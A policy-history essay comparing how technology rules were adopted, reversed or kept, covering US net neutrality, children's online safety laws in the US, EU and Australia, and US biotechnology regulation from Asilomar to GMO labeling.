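The early framework was a short list of nonbinding principles. In August 2005 the FCC (2005) declared that consumers were entitled to reach any lawful content, run the applications they chose, connect any device that didn't harm the network, and choose among competing providers. All four sitting commissioners, two Republicans and two Democrats, approved the statement. On the same day they reclassified telephone companies' broadband as an information service, as cable broadband already was, so the principles softened a large deregulation. Few people outside the industry noticed the principles.

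The first attempt to enforce them failed. Comcast had secretly slowed file-sharing programs, and the FCC's *Formal Complaint of Free Press and Public Knowledge Against Comcast Corporation* (2008) ruled against the company 3 to 2, with the Republican chairman joining two Democrats. The D.C. appeals court threw out the order in April 2010 because the FCC could not identify a statute that gave it this power.

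That December the FCC adopted binding rules, again by 3 to 2, this time with three Democrats outvoting two Republicans. The rules barred home-internet providers from blocking lawful content or discriminating unreasonably among traffic, and gave mobile carriers more freedom. But the FCC left broadband in the information category. Verizon sued, and in January 2014 the D.C. court struck down both prohibitions because of that classification, leaving only a duty to disclose network practices.

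The commissioners had thus divided by party before the mass public took an interest in 2014. That interest followed a proposal by a new chairman, Tom Wheeler, to let providers sell faster delivery on "commercially reasonable" terms. On June 1 the comedian John Oliver spent 13 minutes of his television program on the subject and asked viewers to write to the FCC. The FCC received nearly 4 million comments in all. In November President Obama called for common-carrier regulation, and in February 2015 the FCC voted 3 to 2 to reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service. It banned blocking, paid priority and throttling (deliberately slowing particular traffic).

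This sequence fits Culpepper's claim that business loses power as the public pays more attention to an issue, since the providers ended up with a much stricter rule than Wheeler had first proposed. But the comments were not the only cause. The court had just shown that a rule without reclassification would probably fail, and a president had publicly taken a side.

### The repeal and the fake comments

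The FCC repealed the rule after the presidency changed hands, despite the public attention it had drawn. Ajit Pai, whom Donald Trump made chairman in 2017, had voted against the 2015 order. In December 2017 the FCC voted 3 to 2 to return broadband to the information category, citing regulatory uncertainty and the cost of compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Net Neutrality Law*. The repeal took effect in June 2018.

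The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the repeal, a record, but the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. Large internet providers had hired marketing firms to collect comments supporting repeal. The firms earned more than $4 million and produced 8.5 million fakes. Investigators found no evidence that the providers knew of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). Government Technology reported that another 7.7 million fakes, which opposed repeal, apparently came from one 19-year-old college student.

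Without the fakes, the total for 2017 is a little over 4 million, about the same as in 2014, though the 2014 total may include some fakes too. So interest was high in both years, but it probably did not grow as much as the raw totals, which rose more than fivefold. The comments also cannot show how much net neutrality mattered to anyone's vote.

Ordinary Republicans don't seem to have demanded the repeal. In December 2017 the University of Maryland gave a sample of voters the arguments on both sides, and 83% opposed repeal, including 75% of Republicans. Most respondents had probably never thought about the question, so this is weak evidence that they cared much about it. But it suggests that the polarization was mainly among officials and politicians.

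### How courts stopped the swings

From 1984 until 2024, the doctrine established in *Chevron* required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently. Under *Brand X*, an agency could also change its reading if it gave adequate reasons. The D.C. appeals court therefore upheld the 2015 order and, in 2019, most of the repeal, though the two rested on opposite readings of the same words.

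In April 2024 the FCC's Democratic majority voted 3 to 2 to restore most of the 2015 rules, according to *FCC Reinstates Net Neutrality Rules* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Two months later, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves. The Sixth Circuit suspended the new rules in August, before they took effect. In January 2025 it struck them down, writing that "we can end the FCC's vacillations". The groups that had defended the rules in court decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

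The August decision rested partly on the *major questions doctrine*, under which an agency needs especially clear permission from Congress to decide matters of "vast economic and political significance". The judges did not need the doctrine for their final ruling, but it may make public attention to an issue a reason for courts to doubt that an agency can decide it. An agency may therefore find a rule easier to defend in court if it adopts the rule before the public starts to care about the issue.

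The end of *Chevron* also affects old and new rules differently. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that specific orders that courts upheld under *Chevron* may be safe, while new orders are open to challenge even if they rely on a theory that courts once accepted. Companies that dislike a new rule therefore have a better chance of defeating it, and an agency can't be confident of reviving an old one.

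*Loper Bright* should make policy swing less often, because new commissioners can no longer simply choose the other reading of the statute. A lottery sent the 2024 case to the Sixth Circuit, so a future FCC could still adopt a new order and hope that a different appeals court hears the challenge, though this looks unlikely to succeed.

### Why the rule swung

The president appoints the FCC's five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, and chooses the chair. No more than three may belong to one party, so a new president can usually expect a 3–2 majority soon. Joe Biden had to wait until September 2023 for his because the Senate would not confirm his first nominee for the deciding seat. That majority adopted its net neutrality rule only two months before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*.

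Congress could have settled the matter at any point. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel the repeal under the Congressional Review Act, but the House never voted on it. In April 2019 the Democratic-controlled House voted 232 to 190 for a bill to restore the 2015 rules, which the Senate ignored. Several other House bills that year, mostly from Republicans, would have written basic net neutrality duties into law while denying the FCC the power to treat broadband as a telecommunications service. In 2022 Democrats, including Ron Wyden, proposed a bill to classify broadband explicitly as a telecommunications service.

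The parties were therefore closer on what providers should be allowed to do than on how much power the FCC should have over them. Democrats wanted an agency that could deal with new forms of discrimination by providers, and Republicans feared that such an agency would eventually regulate prices. Both concerns are reasonable. In the 2015 order, the FCC declined to use most of its powers over prices, but a later commission could have reversed that decision.

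Stalemate in Congress protected Section 230 because a statute stays in force when Congress does nothing. But when a statute is unclear and an agency decides what it means, inaction by Congress leaves that decision to whoever runs the agency, so the rule can change when the agency's leadership does.

Policy feedback was weak too. Netflix had campaigned for strong rules in 2014, but by 2017 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, said the company had grown big enough to get the deals it wanted. The smaller companies that still needed protection had less money for lobbying, and the internet providers kept fighting the rule.

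The federal rule counts as *reversed back and forth*. The bans on blocking and discrimination were in force from November 2011 to January 2014 and from June 2015 to June 2018, or about five of the 21 years since the policy statement. One could instead treat light regulation of broadband as the early framework, which has survived with one interruption. Jeffrey Sutton, the Sixth Circuit's chief judge, made roughly this point when he wrote that the FCC had departed from that approach for only three of 28 years. But this section follows the 2005 principles because they were the first general statement of how providers should treat traffic.

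### California keeps a rule of its own

The 2017 repeal also tried to pre-empt state net neutrality laws. The D.C. Circuit struck down that part in 2019, because the agency had given up its authority over broadband by reclassifying it and so couldn't bar states from regulating it. The ruling left room for states to adopt their own rules.

California's 2018 law, SB-822, essentially copies the FCC's 2015 rules into state law, according to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Approves California's Net Neutrality Law* (2022). It also bans some *zero-rating*, in which a provider exempts chosen services from a customer's data limit. Providers challenged the law, but the Ninth Circuit let California enforce it in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), for much the same reason the D.C. court had given. The providers then dropped their case, according to Eggerton's *ISPs Drop Challenge to California Net Neutrality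 Law*. Even the 2024 federal order would have left California's law in place, according to JD Supra's *FCC reinstates network neutrality rules*. Washington and Oregon have their own net neutrality laws.

The federal government has since used broadband funding as another way to press California. In 2021 Congress created a fund of roughly $42 billion to extend high-speed internet. In November 2025 the Trump administration issued terms that require any state taking the money to stop enforcing net neutrality rules against providers that receive a share. This clause, Condition 50, covers everything those providers sell in the state, including service the fund did not pay for. Van Schewick (2026), a Stanford law professor who supports the state's law, writes in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* that the condition would last fourteen years and shield three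 of California's four major home-internet providers.

In early November 2026 California became the last state to accept its share, $1.4 billion, while objecting to the terms (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). The state's utilities commission wrote that it could not waive its legal duties or bind other officials who enforce the law. Federal officials answered that the letter did not alter the agreement (The Dispute Index, 2026, *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition*). Van Schewick agrees that it did not, but thinks the letter preserves California's arguments for court. If those arguments fail, SB-822 could lose most of its effect without being repealed.

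### Investment and throttling

Both sides predicted large effects, but the evidence is mixed. The economist Christopher Hooton found that the American rule changes had no measurable effect on providers' investment. He worked for a trade group of internet companies that favored the rules, which is a reason for some caution. Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues compared wealthy countries and found that net neutrality rules substantially reduced investment in fiber networks. Their comparison covers more rules and more years, but countries that adopt such rules may differ in other ways that affect investment. The American record is also a poor test because companies plan networks many years ahead, and no provider in 2016 could assume that the 2015 order would last.

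David Choffnes and colleagues at Northeastern University collected tests from more than 100,000 users of a phone app, mostly during 2018. They found that large American mobile carriers were slowing video from services such as YouTube and Netflix, even when their networks weren't busy. The practice began before the repeal. T-Mobile started slowing video by default in November 2015, a few months after the strict rules took effect. Customers could turn the setting off, and the FCC never punished the company for it.

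California's law more clearly changed what companies did. When it became enforceable in 2021, AT&T and Verizon promptly stopped exempting their own video services from customers' data limits, according to van Schewick. AT&T said it could not limit the change to California.

Home-internet providers did not start blocking websites after the 2018 repeal, though some campaigners had feared they would. Opponents of regulation can fairly cite this as evidence for their view. Van Schewick argues that the threat of enforcement restrains providers even when no regulator acts, and during these years they did face state laws and a real chance that federal rules would return. Both views fit what happened. If Condition 50 holds up in court, California's largest providers will have much less to fear from the state for fourteen years, which would better test which view is right.

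## Social media: children's privacy, age limits and platform duties

When Facebook launched in 2004, nobody had written rules for social networks, but three older laws for websites already covered much of what they did: Section 230, a 1998 American act on children's personal data, and a 2000 European directive on companies that store other people's material.

### How 13 became the minimum age

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a website to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. In 1998, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed 212 children's websites and found that 89% collected personal details and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over this. That October, within months of the survey, Congress passed COPPA as part of a very large spending law, alongside a measure on online pornography that drew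 far more attention.

The age limit of 13 was a compromise. The FTC thought children of 12 and under were too young to understand what information they were giving away. An early draft of the bill also covered older teenagers and would have given their parents notice and a chance to object. Civil liberties groups warned that this might deter teenagers from looking for information about abuse or sexuality, and the sponsors dropped the older group. Edward Markey, who led the effort in the House, said two decades later that even then he had thought 13 was too young.

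A website aimed at children must follow the act, but a general website must do so only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. A social network could therefore ask for a date of birth, turn away anyone who gave an age under 13 and treat everyone else as old enough. Most networks did this, and because they used the same terms abroad, an American rule about data became something close to a worldwide minimum age for joining. Many children lied about their age, often with help. In Australia, most 8- to 12-year-olds on social media had their parents' support in opening an account, according to the Royal Children's Hospital's *Why Early Adolescence Matters*.

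### Europe's exemption for hosts

The European Community adopted its E-Commerce Directive in June 2000, mainly to make online trade across borders easier. Liability was one of several subjects it covered, along with electronic contracts and unsolicited email, and few voters followed any of them.

Under the directive, a company that hosts other people's material is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it does know, it must remove the content promptly or lose the exemption. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything their users post. The removal rule is roughly the one Kenneth Zeran wanted from the American courts, and it gives companies an incentive to delete too much, as the judges in his case feared.

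### How opinion turned

In 2015, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, according to *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The Pew Research Center found that only half of Americans still thought so by 2019.

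According to CSIS, liberal and conservative views on regulation began to separate with the 2016 election. By 2018, 64% of Republicans believed social media platforms favored liberal views. In 2021, Facebook and Twitter banned Donald Trump, and the parties fought over false claims about vaccines. After that, the parties' positions on what platforms should remove were largely fixed.

In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents that included research on how Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The documents angered senators of both parties, who could share this concern about children because it didn't require them to decide which political posts should stay up.

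These polls measure approval, not how much voters cared. Governments' later actions are probably better evidence of that. From about 2024, several national leaders made a minimum age for social media a prominent promise, which they would hardly have done if they thought parents didn't care.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, a new general regulation for online platforms, in December 2020, when the subject already had wide public attention. The Parliament approved it in July 2022 by 539 votes to 54. The Act kept the old directive's hosting exemption almost unchanged and also kept its ban on general monitoring. It made clear that a company doesn't lose the exemption merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content. In the United States, the Prodigy ruling had created the risk that such voluntary checks would make a company liable.

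The act then added a long list of duties. Every host must give people a way to report illegal content and must explain its decision when it removes something. Online platforms may not use profiles of minors to target advertising at them. The heaviest duties fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year they must assess the risks their services create, including risks to minors, take steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it imposed its first such fine, €120 million, on X for misleading "verified" badges, poor access to data about advertising and poor access to data for researchers.

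This is a clear case of layering. Facebook is still not liable for an illegal post it does not know about, but the Commission can now fine it for carelessly running a system that spreads such posts.

The exemption probably survived because it already addressed the complaint that most damaged Section 230. A European company that ignores a victim can lose its protection, so Europe had fewer cases like that of the man who begged Grindr to remove fake profiles. The exemption also had a wide range of defenders. Large platforms wanted it, small hosts couldn't have paid for the alternative, and digital rights groups feared that companies without it would filter everything automatically.

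The directive's hosting exemption has still narrowed somewhat. In 2019 the EU made large video and file-sharing platforms directly responsible for much of the copyrighted material their users upload. A December 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice could matter more. Somebody had posted a false advertisement for sexual services on a Romanian classifieds site, using a real woman's photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, which should have been enough under the directive. The court held that the exemption does not excuse a site from data protection law, and that the site should have checked such an advertisement before publishing it. If judges extend this reasoning to ordinary posts on social networks, the exemption will become much narrower. So far they have not, and the directive's hosting rule is best labelled *kept and added to*.

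### Australia's minimum age of 16

Australia's Parliament set its age limit while the public was watching closely. It passed the Social Media Minimum Age Act in late November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it, and both main parties voted in favor. Since December 10, 2025, social media companies have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, applies the rule to ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Companies that break the law can be fined up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million). Children and parents face no penalty, and children can still watch whatever a platform shows to people without accounts.

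Companies removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to early figures in eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. But Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these must have been second accounts or unused accounts. The figure also doesn't show how many new accounts children opened.

Surveys are a better guide. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), prepared with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, compares answers from just before the law took effect with answers from March and April 2026. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. The true fall in accounts may be somewhat larger, because Meta (2026) removed more than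 500,000 of them shortly before the law took effect, while eSafety was still collecting its first round of answers.

Independent researchers found even less change. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Their main test compared teenagers just below 16 with those just above it. If the law worked, use should have jumped at age 16, but they found no such jump.

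This null result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers planned their sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use and could easily have missed a gap of five or ten. They also recruited mostly through parents who volunteered, who may not be typical. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. The two studies are compatible, and both suggest that the law had a small effect in its first months.

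Most children who kept their accounts did so easily. Half told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Over a third had listed their age as 16 or more. There was little measurable change in children's wellbeing, which is unsurprising because most were still using the same apps.

Attitudes moved a little more. One argument for a legal limit is that if only one parent says no, their child may be isolated, whereas a rule for everyone removes the pressure on parents to give in. The share of children who agreed that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and fewer parents felt pressure to conform to what others allowed. But the share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, so some children seem to have responded to the law by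 telling their parents less.

Enforcement has been slow. In March 2026 eSafety (2026) announced investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and hoped to decide on any action by mid-year. By August 19 it had not started a case for penalties, according to MLex (2026), a news service on regulation. The commissioner told senators that "we do not have a fine-issuing button" (eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*), since the regulator must prove in court that a company failed to take reasonable steps. That is hard to prove when the law doesn't specify how companies must check age. In June the government said it was considering a stronger law.

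The law also faces a constitutional challenge. Australia has no general right to free speech, but its courts have found an implied freedom of political communication in the constitution. On November 3, 2026, the High Court began hearing claims by Reddit and by the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, that the age limit violates this freedom (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). The court often takes months to decide.

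Other governments began to act before the results were known. The European Parliament called for age limits in November 2025, before Australia's took effect. In June 2026 Britain announced a similar ban for under-16s with some extra restrictions. By then, Barnes and colleagues write, the French National Assembly had passed a limit of 15, and Denmark, Spain, Malaysia and others were considering their own. Older EU rules are an obstacle to the French limit because they restrict what one member state can demand of a platform based in another. An earlier French limit, from 2023, never took effect because the Commission thought it conflicted with those rules.

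### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Research on social media and teenagers' mental health supports these laws less than their popularity might suggest. Reviews have found only small associations between the two, according to *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Most of the studies are also correlational, and the association may arise partly because teenagers who are already depressed spend more time on apps such as Instagram.

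A small average effect could still hide serious harm to a minority. Many early studies measured "screen time", which counts an hour of talking with friends the same as an hour of videos about dieting. Some harms, such as grooming, are also serious whether or not social media use correlates with depression. The editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites a study for the Australian government which found that about 14% of children aged 10 to 15 had experienced grooming and more than half had experienced bullying online. Those figures don't show how much grooming an age limit would prevent, because adults can also approach children through games and messaging apps, and children's use of both rose after the Australian law began.

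Facebook reached American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, which created a natural experiment. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that students' mental health became slightly worse after it arrived. This is some of the better evidence that social media can cause harm. But the students were adults, and Facebook in those years had no endless stream of recommended videos, so the effect on a 13-year-old today could be larger or smaller.

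The age at which children start using social media may matter too. In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) followed a group of Australian adolescents over time. They write that there is "little robust scientific evidence available to inform age-based policy decisions", but they think their results show some value in waiting until children are older.

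It is therefore reasonable to worry about young adolescents in particular, but this research doesn't support 16 as the right age, just as research didn't support 13 in 1998. More than 140 academics signed a statement against the Australian law, according to Pursuit's *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents*. They accept that social media does harm but would rather make companies redesign their products to be less addictive. That seems to address the likely causes better, and it would also protect 17-year-olds. But researchers have little direct evidence on which features are harmful, so a rule against autoplay or infinite scroll would also be a guess. A government can sensibly act before there is proof, especially if it measures the effects as carefully as Australia is doing. Still, the new rules follow parents' concern much more closely than the research.

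### Two bills in Congress

American senators chose to regulate how platforms are designed. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), by Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would give platforms a *duty of care*. According to CT Mirror, a company would have to "exercise reasonable care" when designing its product to reduce listed harms to minors, including certain mental health disorders, drug addiction and sexual abuse. The Senate passed a version in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, with Ron Wyden, who had helped write Section 230, among the three opponents. The House never voted on it.

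In 2026 the House passed its own bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), which combines more than a dozen measures. It would block private messaging for children under 13 and disappearing messages for those under 17, and would require pornographic websites to verify users' ages (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). It also includes a version of KOSA that replaces the duty of care with a requirement for "reasonable policies" against harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales. The Senate bill also covers anxiety, depression and eating disorders, which are much harder to trace to a particular company decision.

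The KIDS Act left committee in March on a party-line vote. Its Republican sponsor, Brett Guthrie, then made a deal with the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, whose main concern was pre-emption. The deal made the federal rules a minimum and lets states add their own duty of care. On June 29 the House approved the bill by 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Leaders used a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority.

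KOSA's sponsors, Blackburn and Blumenthal, rejected the bill the same day, calling it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in their *Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). Some supporters of a duty of care also worried about its effect on lawsuits. Families had just begun to win in court, with the March verdicts against Meta and Google, and the law professor Mary Graw Leary warned that companies would use the weaker federal standard to defend themselves in such cases. Pallone's floor for state laws partly addresses her concern, but a company could still tell a jury that it had adopted the policies Congress asked for.

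Free speech groups objected from the other side. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that a platform with special duties toward minors has to find out which users are minors, and will end up asking adults for a passport or a face scan. This is plausible, because Australia's regulator treated it as a failure when companies relied heavily on the ages users gave them.

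On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA without opposition, and Blackburn said the bill had 75 cosponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). That is well above the 60 votes needed to end debate, but ending debate takes days, and senators can skip the wait only if nobody objects. On October 5 Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked an attempt to speed the bill through, as Charles (2026) reported in *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation*. Paul had also opposed the 2024 version, calling it a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences" in a speech (*Congressional Record*, 2024).

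As of early December 2026, neither KOSA nor the KIDS Act is law. Like the bill to sunset Section 230, both will lapse on January 3 unless Congress attaches them to the defense bill or passes them separately.

Both bills have large majorities from both parties, so the parties' opposite complaints about Section 230 don't explain this stalemate. The two chambers disagree about one clause, and each would apparently rather wait than accept the other's version. A system with this many veto points can leave a subject unregulated for years even when nearly everyone wants a law.

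### COPPA after 28 years

Congress has not changed COPPA's basic rule since 1998, but the FTC has updated the regulations under it. In 2013 it extended them to photographs, location data and cookies that track a child across sites. In 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle charges that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels without their parents' consent. In January 2025 all five commissioners, from both parties, approved further limits, such as requiring separate parental consent before a company shares a child's data with most other firms. The Trump administration let these take effect in June. The FCC never achieved similar continuity on net neutrality, partly because COPPA defined fairly clearly what the FTC should regulate, which left a new majority less to reinterpret.

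COPPA has also drifted. In 1998 children mostly used websites made for children, where the act plainly applies, but they later moved to general platforms, where companies can usually avoid it because of the "actual knowledge" test. The FTC's updates and the YouTube case partly made up for this, and children's sites and apps must still get parents' consent. On balance COPPA belongs under *kept and added to*, although someone mainly concerned about 11-year-olds on Instagram could fairly call it narrowed in practice.

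COPPA created fewer opponents than Jordan and Moore would expect from a regulation, probably because a social network could avoid most of the compliance costs by asking users for their date of birth.

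## Biotechnology in the United States: from Asilomar to the Coordinated Framework

The first American rules for genetic engineering came from the scientists who were doing it. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA cut from one organism to DNA from another and put the combined molecule, called *recombinant DNA*, into a bacterium, which copied the molecule every time the cell divided. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut.

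Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to give *E. coli* some DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. In an interview quoted in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, he recalled that after he lectured on his work in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people stayed up until midnight arguing about the hazards. Critics asked what would happen if such a bacterium escaped and settled in people's intestines. Nobody knew, so Berg put off the experiment.

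### The pause and the guidelines

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the first kind gave bacteria antibiotic resistance genes that their species lacked, which could create untreatable infections. The second linked DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to one another. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied.

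In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how the work could resume. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarizes the two principles they agreed on. Scientists should plan containment as part of every experiment, and the level of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. That made agreement easier, but critics have complained ever since that a small group of scientists defined a public question as a technical one.

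The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these proposals into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with good hygiene |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments and warning signs |
| P3 | Air that flows inward from the corridor, and safety cabinets for the work |
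| P4 | Airlocks, sealed cabinets, and a shower and change of clothes before leaving |

There were also three levels of biological containment, based on how well the bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which already does badly in the gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain until no more than about one bacterium in 100 million would survive an escape. EK3 required tests in animals and people to confirm this.

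The NIH guidelines assigned each experiment a level of physical containment (P1 to P4) and a level of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). Cloning random pieces of monkey DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because DNA from our close relatives seemed the most likely to carry viruses that infect humans. For fish DNA, P2 with EK2 was usually enough. The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release of organisms containing recombinant DNA into the environment. But they bound only institutions that took NIH money, so a private company could legally ignore them.

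### Cambridge and Congress

The public became involved almost at once. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in an old biology building that had a persistent ant problem, and some of its professors, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had been feuding with Harvard for years. In June and July 1976 he held public hearings in front of television cameras and talked of Frankenstein's monster.

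The Cambridge city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend all P3 and P4 work and appointed a board of citizens from outside the field, including a nurse and a heating-oil dealer, to study the question. After months of evening meetings, the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards, and the council made this city law in February 1977. The law evidently didn't drive the industry away, since Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centers of biotechnology.

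This is a small but encouraging test of an expert rule. Ordinary people with no stake in the rule heard its strongest critics, then kept it and made it somewhat stricter. Few other early technology rules have been tested in a similar way.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wanted a federal commission to regulate all such work, including in companies, and would have let cities set stricter rules. Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat, proposed a milder House bill that would mainly have extended the NIH guidelines to everyone and pre-empted most local rules. University scientists lobbied hard against the commission. Kennedy gave up on his bill that autumn, and by the end of 1978 no bill had reached a floor vote in either chamber.

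The evidence had also changed. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could hardly be made to cause an epidemic, even on purpose. The historian Susan Wright has argued that scientists publicized this conclusion selectively to head off legislation. That may be true, but the scientists also seem to have been right about the danger, because nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research in the half-century since.

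NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in December 1978 and again several times in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed little special containment. The guidelines are still in force. NIH could loosen them easily because they were conditions on grants, which an agency can revise without a vote in Congress. Collingridge recommended this kind of correctable decision. If Kennedy's commission had existed, relaxing the rules would probably have taken longer.

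### A division of labor among old laws

Companies soon wanted to take engineered organisms out of the laboratory. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on an engineered bacterium, and investment grew quickly. Scientists at the University of California then asked to spray potato plants with bacteria they had altered to reduce frost damage. NIH approved the test, but the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped it because NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects. It was also unclear which agency should handle such requests.

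The White House's science office answered in June 1986 with the *Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology*. A working group of officials had written it and had published a draft for comment eighteen months earlier, but it drew little attention from voters. As *A call for congressional action* (2025) explains, the framework was a policy about how existing laws would apply to biotechnology, and Congress passed no new statute. It divided the work mainly among three agencies:

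- The Department of Agriculture (USDA) asks whether a plant or microbe could harm other plants.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including those that a plant makes in its own tissues, and some engineered microbes.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the safety of food, animal feed and drugs.

All three agencies review corn that produces its own insecticide. The USDA considers whether the plant could become a pest, the EPA considers whether the insecticide is safe, and the FDA considers whether people and livestock can safely eat the corn. The FDA review is formally voluntary, but seed companies have almost always gone through it because food companies don't want corn that the FDA hasn't reviewed.

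This was deliberate, large-scale conversion. Congress had written these laws for crop diseases, chemical sprays and food additives, and the White House extended them to gene splicing. The industry benefited because this avoided a debate in Congress about whether genetic engineering was acceptable.

The framework's central principle was that agencies should judge the product and not the method. This makes scientific sense, because moving a gene by splicing doesn't in itself make a plant dangerous, and ordinary crosses can produce a harmful one. In the 1960s, breeders used them to create a potato with unsafe levels of a natural toxin. But USDA departed from the principle almost immediately. It had legal power over plant pests, so its 1987 rules covered engineered organisms that contained genetic material from one. Most early engineered crops did, because scientists usually inserted the new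 gene using *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumors in plants. In practice, whether USDA reviewed a crop depended mainly on how it was made.

Coordination was weak too. A committee of senior officials from five agencies was supposed to settle disputes, but it had no statutory power. When EPA proposed rules for engineered microbes, other agencies asked the White House budget office to block them. The committee had stopped working by 1989.

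### StarLink and the fight over labels

The first serious food scare under the framework involved StarLink, an insect-resistant corn. EPA had approved it in 1998 for animal feed only, because its insecticidal protein broke down slowly in digestion, as some allergens do. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that it had found StarLink in taco shells sold in supermarkets. Food companies recalled about 300 products. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested the blood of people who had reported allergic reactions and found no sign that StarLink had caused them, although the test could not completely rule it out.

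The approval had assumed that farmers and grain elevators could keep feed corn out of the food supply, and the scare showed that they could not. The EPA stopped approving such crops for feed alone. The FDA proposed making its voluntary review compulsory but never finished the rule. The agencies continued to divide the work as before, whereas in Europe consumers' hostility to modified crops in the same years led to the repeal of the original law.

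Public attention was probably highest between 2012 and 2016, when campaigners tried to make companies label genetically modified food. Californians voted on a labeling measure in November 2012. Seed and food companies spent about $46 million against it, roughly five times what supporters spent, and it lost with 48.6% of the vote. Similar measures lost narrowly in Washington State in 2013 and in Oregon in 2014, where the margin was 837 votes out of 1.5 million.

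Polls at the time found that around nine in ten Americans wanted labels, but most didn't care very much about the issue. When William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University asked people in 2013 what information was missing from food labels, without first mentioning genetic modification, only 7% brought it up. A well-funded campaign could change many minds in a few weeks, as happened in California, where early polls had shown the labeling measure well ahead.

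Vermont instead passed a labeling law through its legislature, and it took effect on July 1, 2016. The state had about 625,000 people, but its law affected packaging nationwide because national food companies didn't want separate packages for Vermont. Some had already begun to add labels everywhere. The industry turned to Congress, which quickly passed a federal standard with votes from both parties. President Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

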